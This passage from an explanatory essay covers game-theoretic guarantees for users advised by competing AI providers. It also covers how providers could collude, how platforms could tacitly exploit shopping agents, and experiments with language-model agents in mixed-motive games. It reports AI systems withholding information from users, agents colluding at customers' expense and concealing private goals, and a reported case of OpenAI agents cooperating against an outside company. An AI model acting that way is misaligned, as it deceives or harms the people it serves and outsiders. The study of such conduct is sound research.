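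These tests measure average error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error. Suppose a mixture is off by 0.01 in 999 scenarios and by 0.9 in one. Its mean squared error is below 0.001, but its ε is 0.9, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. Collina and colleagues weaken the requirement by showing that the mixture only has to be accurate for outcomes that could occur in an equilibrium or under ideal advice. A competent adviser might still look for the scenario where the mixture is inaccurate.

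They also calculated equilibria for small markets with up to five or six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and usually better. In most of these markets, adding a second provider helped her considerably.

The theorem assumes that the user understands the systems well enough to use them optimally and draws the right conclusions from what they tell her. It also assumes that the providers reach an equilibrium, which is hard to compute even in simpler games. Most importantly, it assumes that the user makes the final decision and that the systems can affect it only through what they tell her. It therefore doesn't cover a system that can act without her permission.

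When AI providers serve many users, it matters whether they can offer different models to different users. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) assume that each provider's utility is a sum of parts, one for each user, and that for every user some mixture of the parts about her matches her own utility. If providers can offer each user a different model, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned system that had only the information all the providers have. If each provider has to offer everyone the same model, in some equilibria the models give users almost no useful information. A provider may withhold information from everyone because it dislikes what a few users would do with it.

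### If the providers collude

An equilibrium rules out only changes that a single provider would make by itself, so the theorem doesn't cover providers that coordinate. Suppose two providers are hiding something from a user. If provider 1 told her, it would gain 1 unit and provider 2 would lose 3. The mixture that matches her utility gives provider 1 a weight of 0.8 and provider 2 a weight of 0.2, so she would gain 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. Acting alone, provider 1 would tell her. But provider 2 can give it 2 units to stay silent, which leaves each provider 1 unit better off than if she were told.

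Such a bribe fails if the weights are equal and the providers value money equally. The user's utility then rises and falls with the providers' combined utility, so anything that harms her makes one provider lose more than the other gains. The drug companies in the table could not profit from a secret agreement to recommend a worse drug unless they cared about their sales to very different degrees, or could threaten each other as well as pay.

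Companies may be able to collude against consumers without communicating. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) studies markets in which AI agents shop for consumers. When online platforms and the sellers who use them each maximise their own profit, both end up exploiting the same weaknesses in the shopping agents. Competing sellers are tempted to undercut each other's prices, but a platform and its sellers may have no such conflict. If every company in the market gains from misleading the consumer in the same way, no combination of the companies' interests will match the consumer's. Competition law is poorly suited to the problem because enforcement usually depends on evidence that companies communicated.

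### Experiments with language-model agents

Experiments with language models give some idea of how AI systems behave when their goals only partly overlap. Researchers can change an agent's goals by changing its instructions. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of this research, uses a number to describe how much weight each agent in a mixed-motive game gives to its own interests and how much to the group's.

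*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested language-model agents in two games where players had partly shared and partly opposed goals. When their instructions described several rounds and a situation in which both could gain, the agents tended to cooperate instead of settling into a Nash equilibrium. The researchers caution that the results depend on the instructions and the model.

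This is encouraging for anyone who has to work with such agents, but less so for a user who relies on them to compete. The drug companies' assistants protect the doctor only because each would expose the others if it benefited from doing so. Yao and colleagues also mention studies of markets in which interacting agents cooperated at customers' expense, charging more than we would expect under competition.

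In *EnactToM* (2026), agents carry out tasks together in a simulated environment with rooms and objects, where each may know things that others don't. In some tasks they share a single goal, and in others they also have private goals. Private goals don't always make success rarer. On the hard tasks, the model Kimi-K2.5 scored 9.3 per cent when agents had private goals and less when they had only a shared one. A private goal can give an agent a clearer idea of what to do next.

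Agents with a common goal usually failed because a useful fact never reached the partner who needed it, so better communication would have helped them. Agents with private goals also had to decide what to keep to themselves. Some announced their private goal at once, which made it easy for their partners to block it, and they would have done better to say less. Others pursued their private goal so eagerly that they ruined the shared task.

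In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), people and language-model agents play a game of conquest. Each player has a different secret objective, and the first to achieve theirs wins. Players can negotiate in private, but nothing forces them to keep their promises, so they form alliances and abandon them as their interests change.

The agents were significantly more reliable partners than people, but they bargained less hard, accepting 67.6 per cent of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 56.3 per cent for people. After the researchers used such differences to write new instructions for the agents, the agents' win rate rose from 22.2 to 32.7 per cent. Because only one player can finish first, a player has less reason to welcome an ally that has learned to bargain harder than one that keeps its promises more reliably.

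In these experiments, everyone affected by the agents' deals took part in the game. Outside the laboratory, deals often affect people who have no part in making them. In August 2026, the research organisation METR reported that OpenAI agents had cooperated with one another against the interests of an outside company. Agents like these could do very well on a test that measured only how well they worked together.
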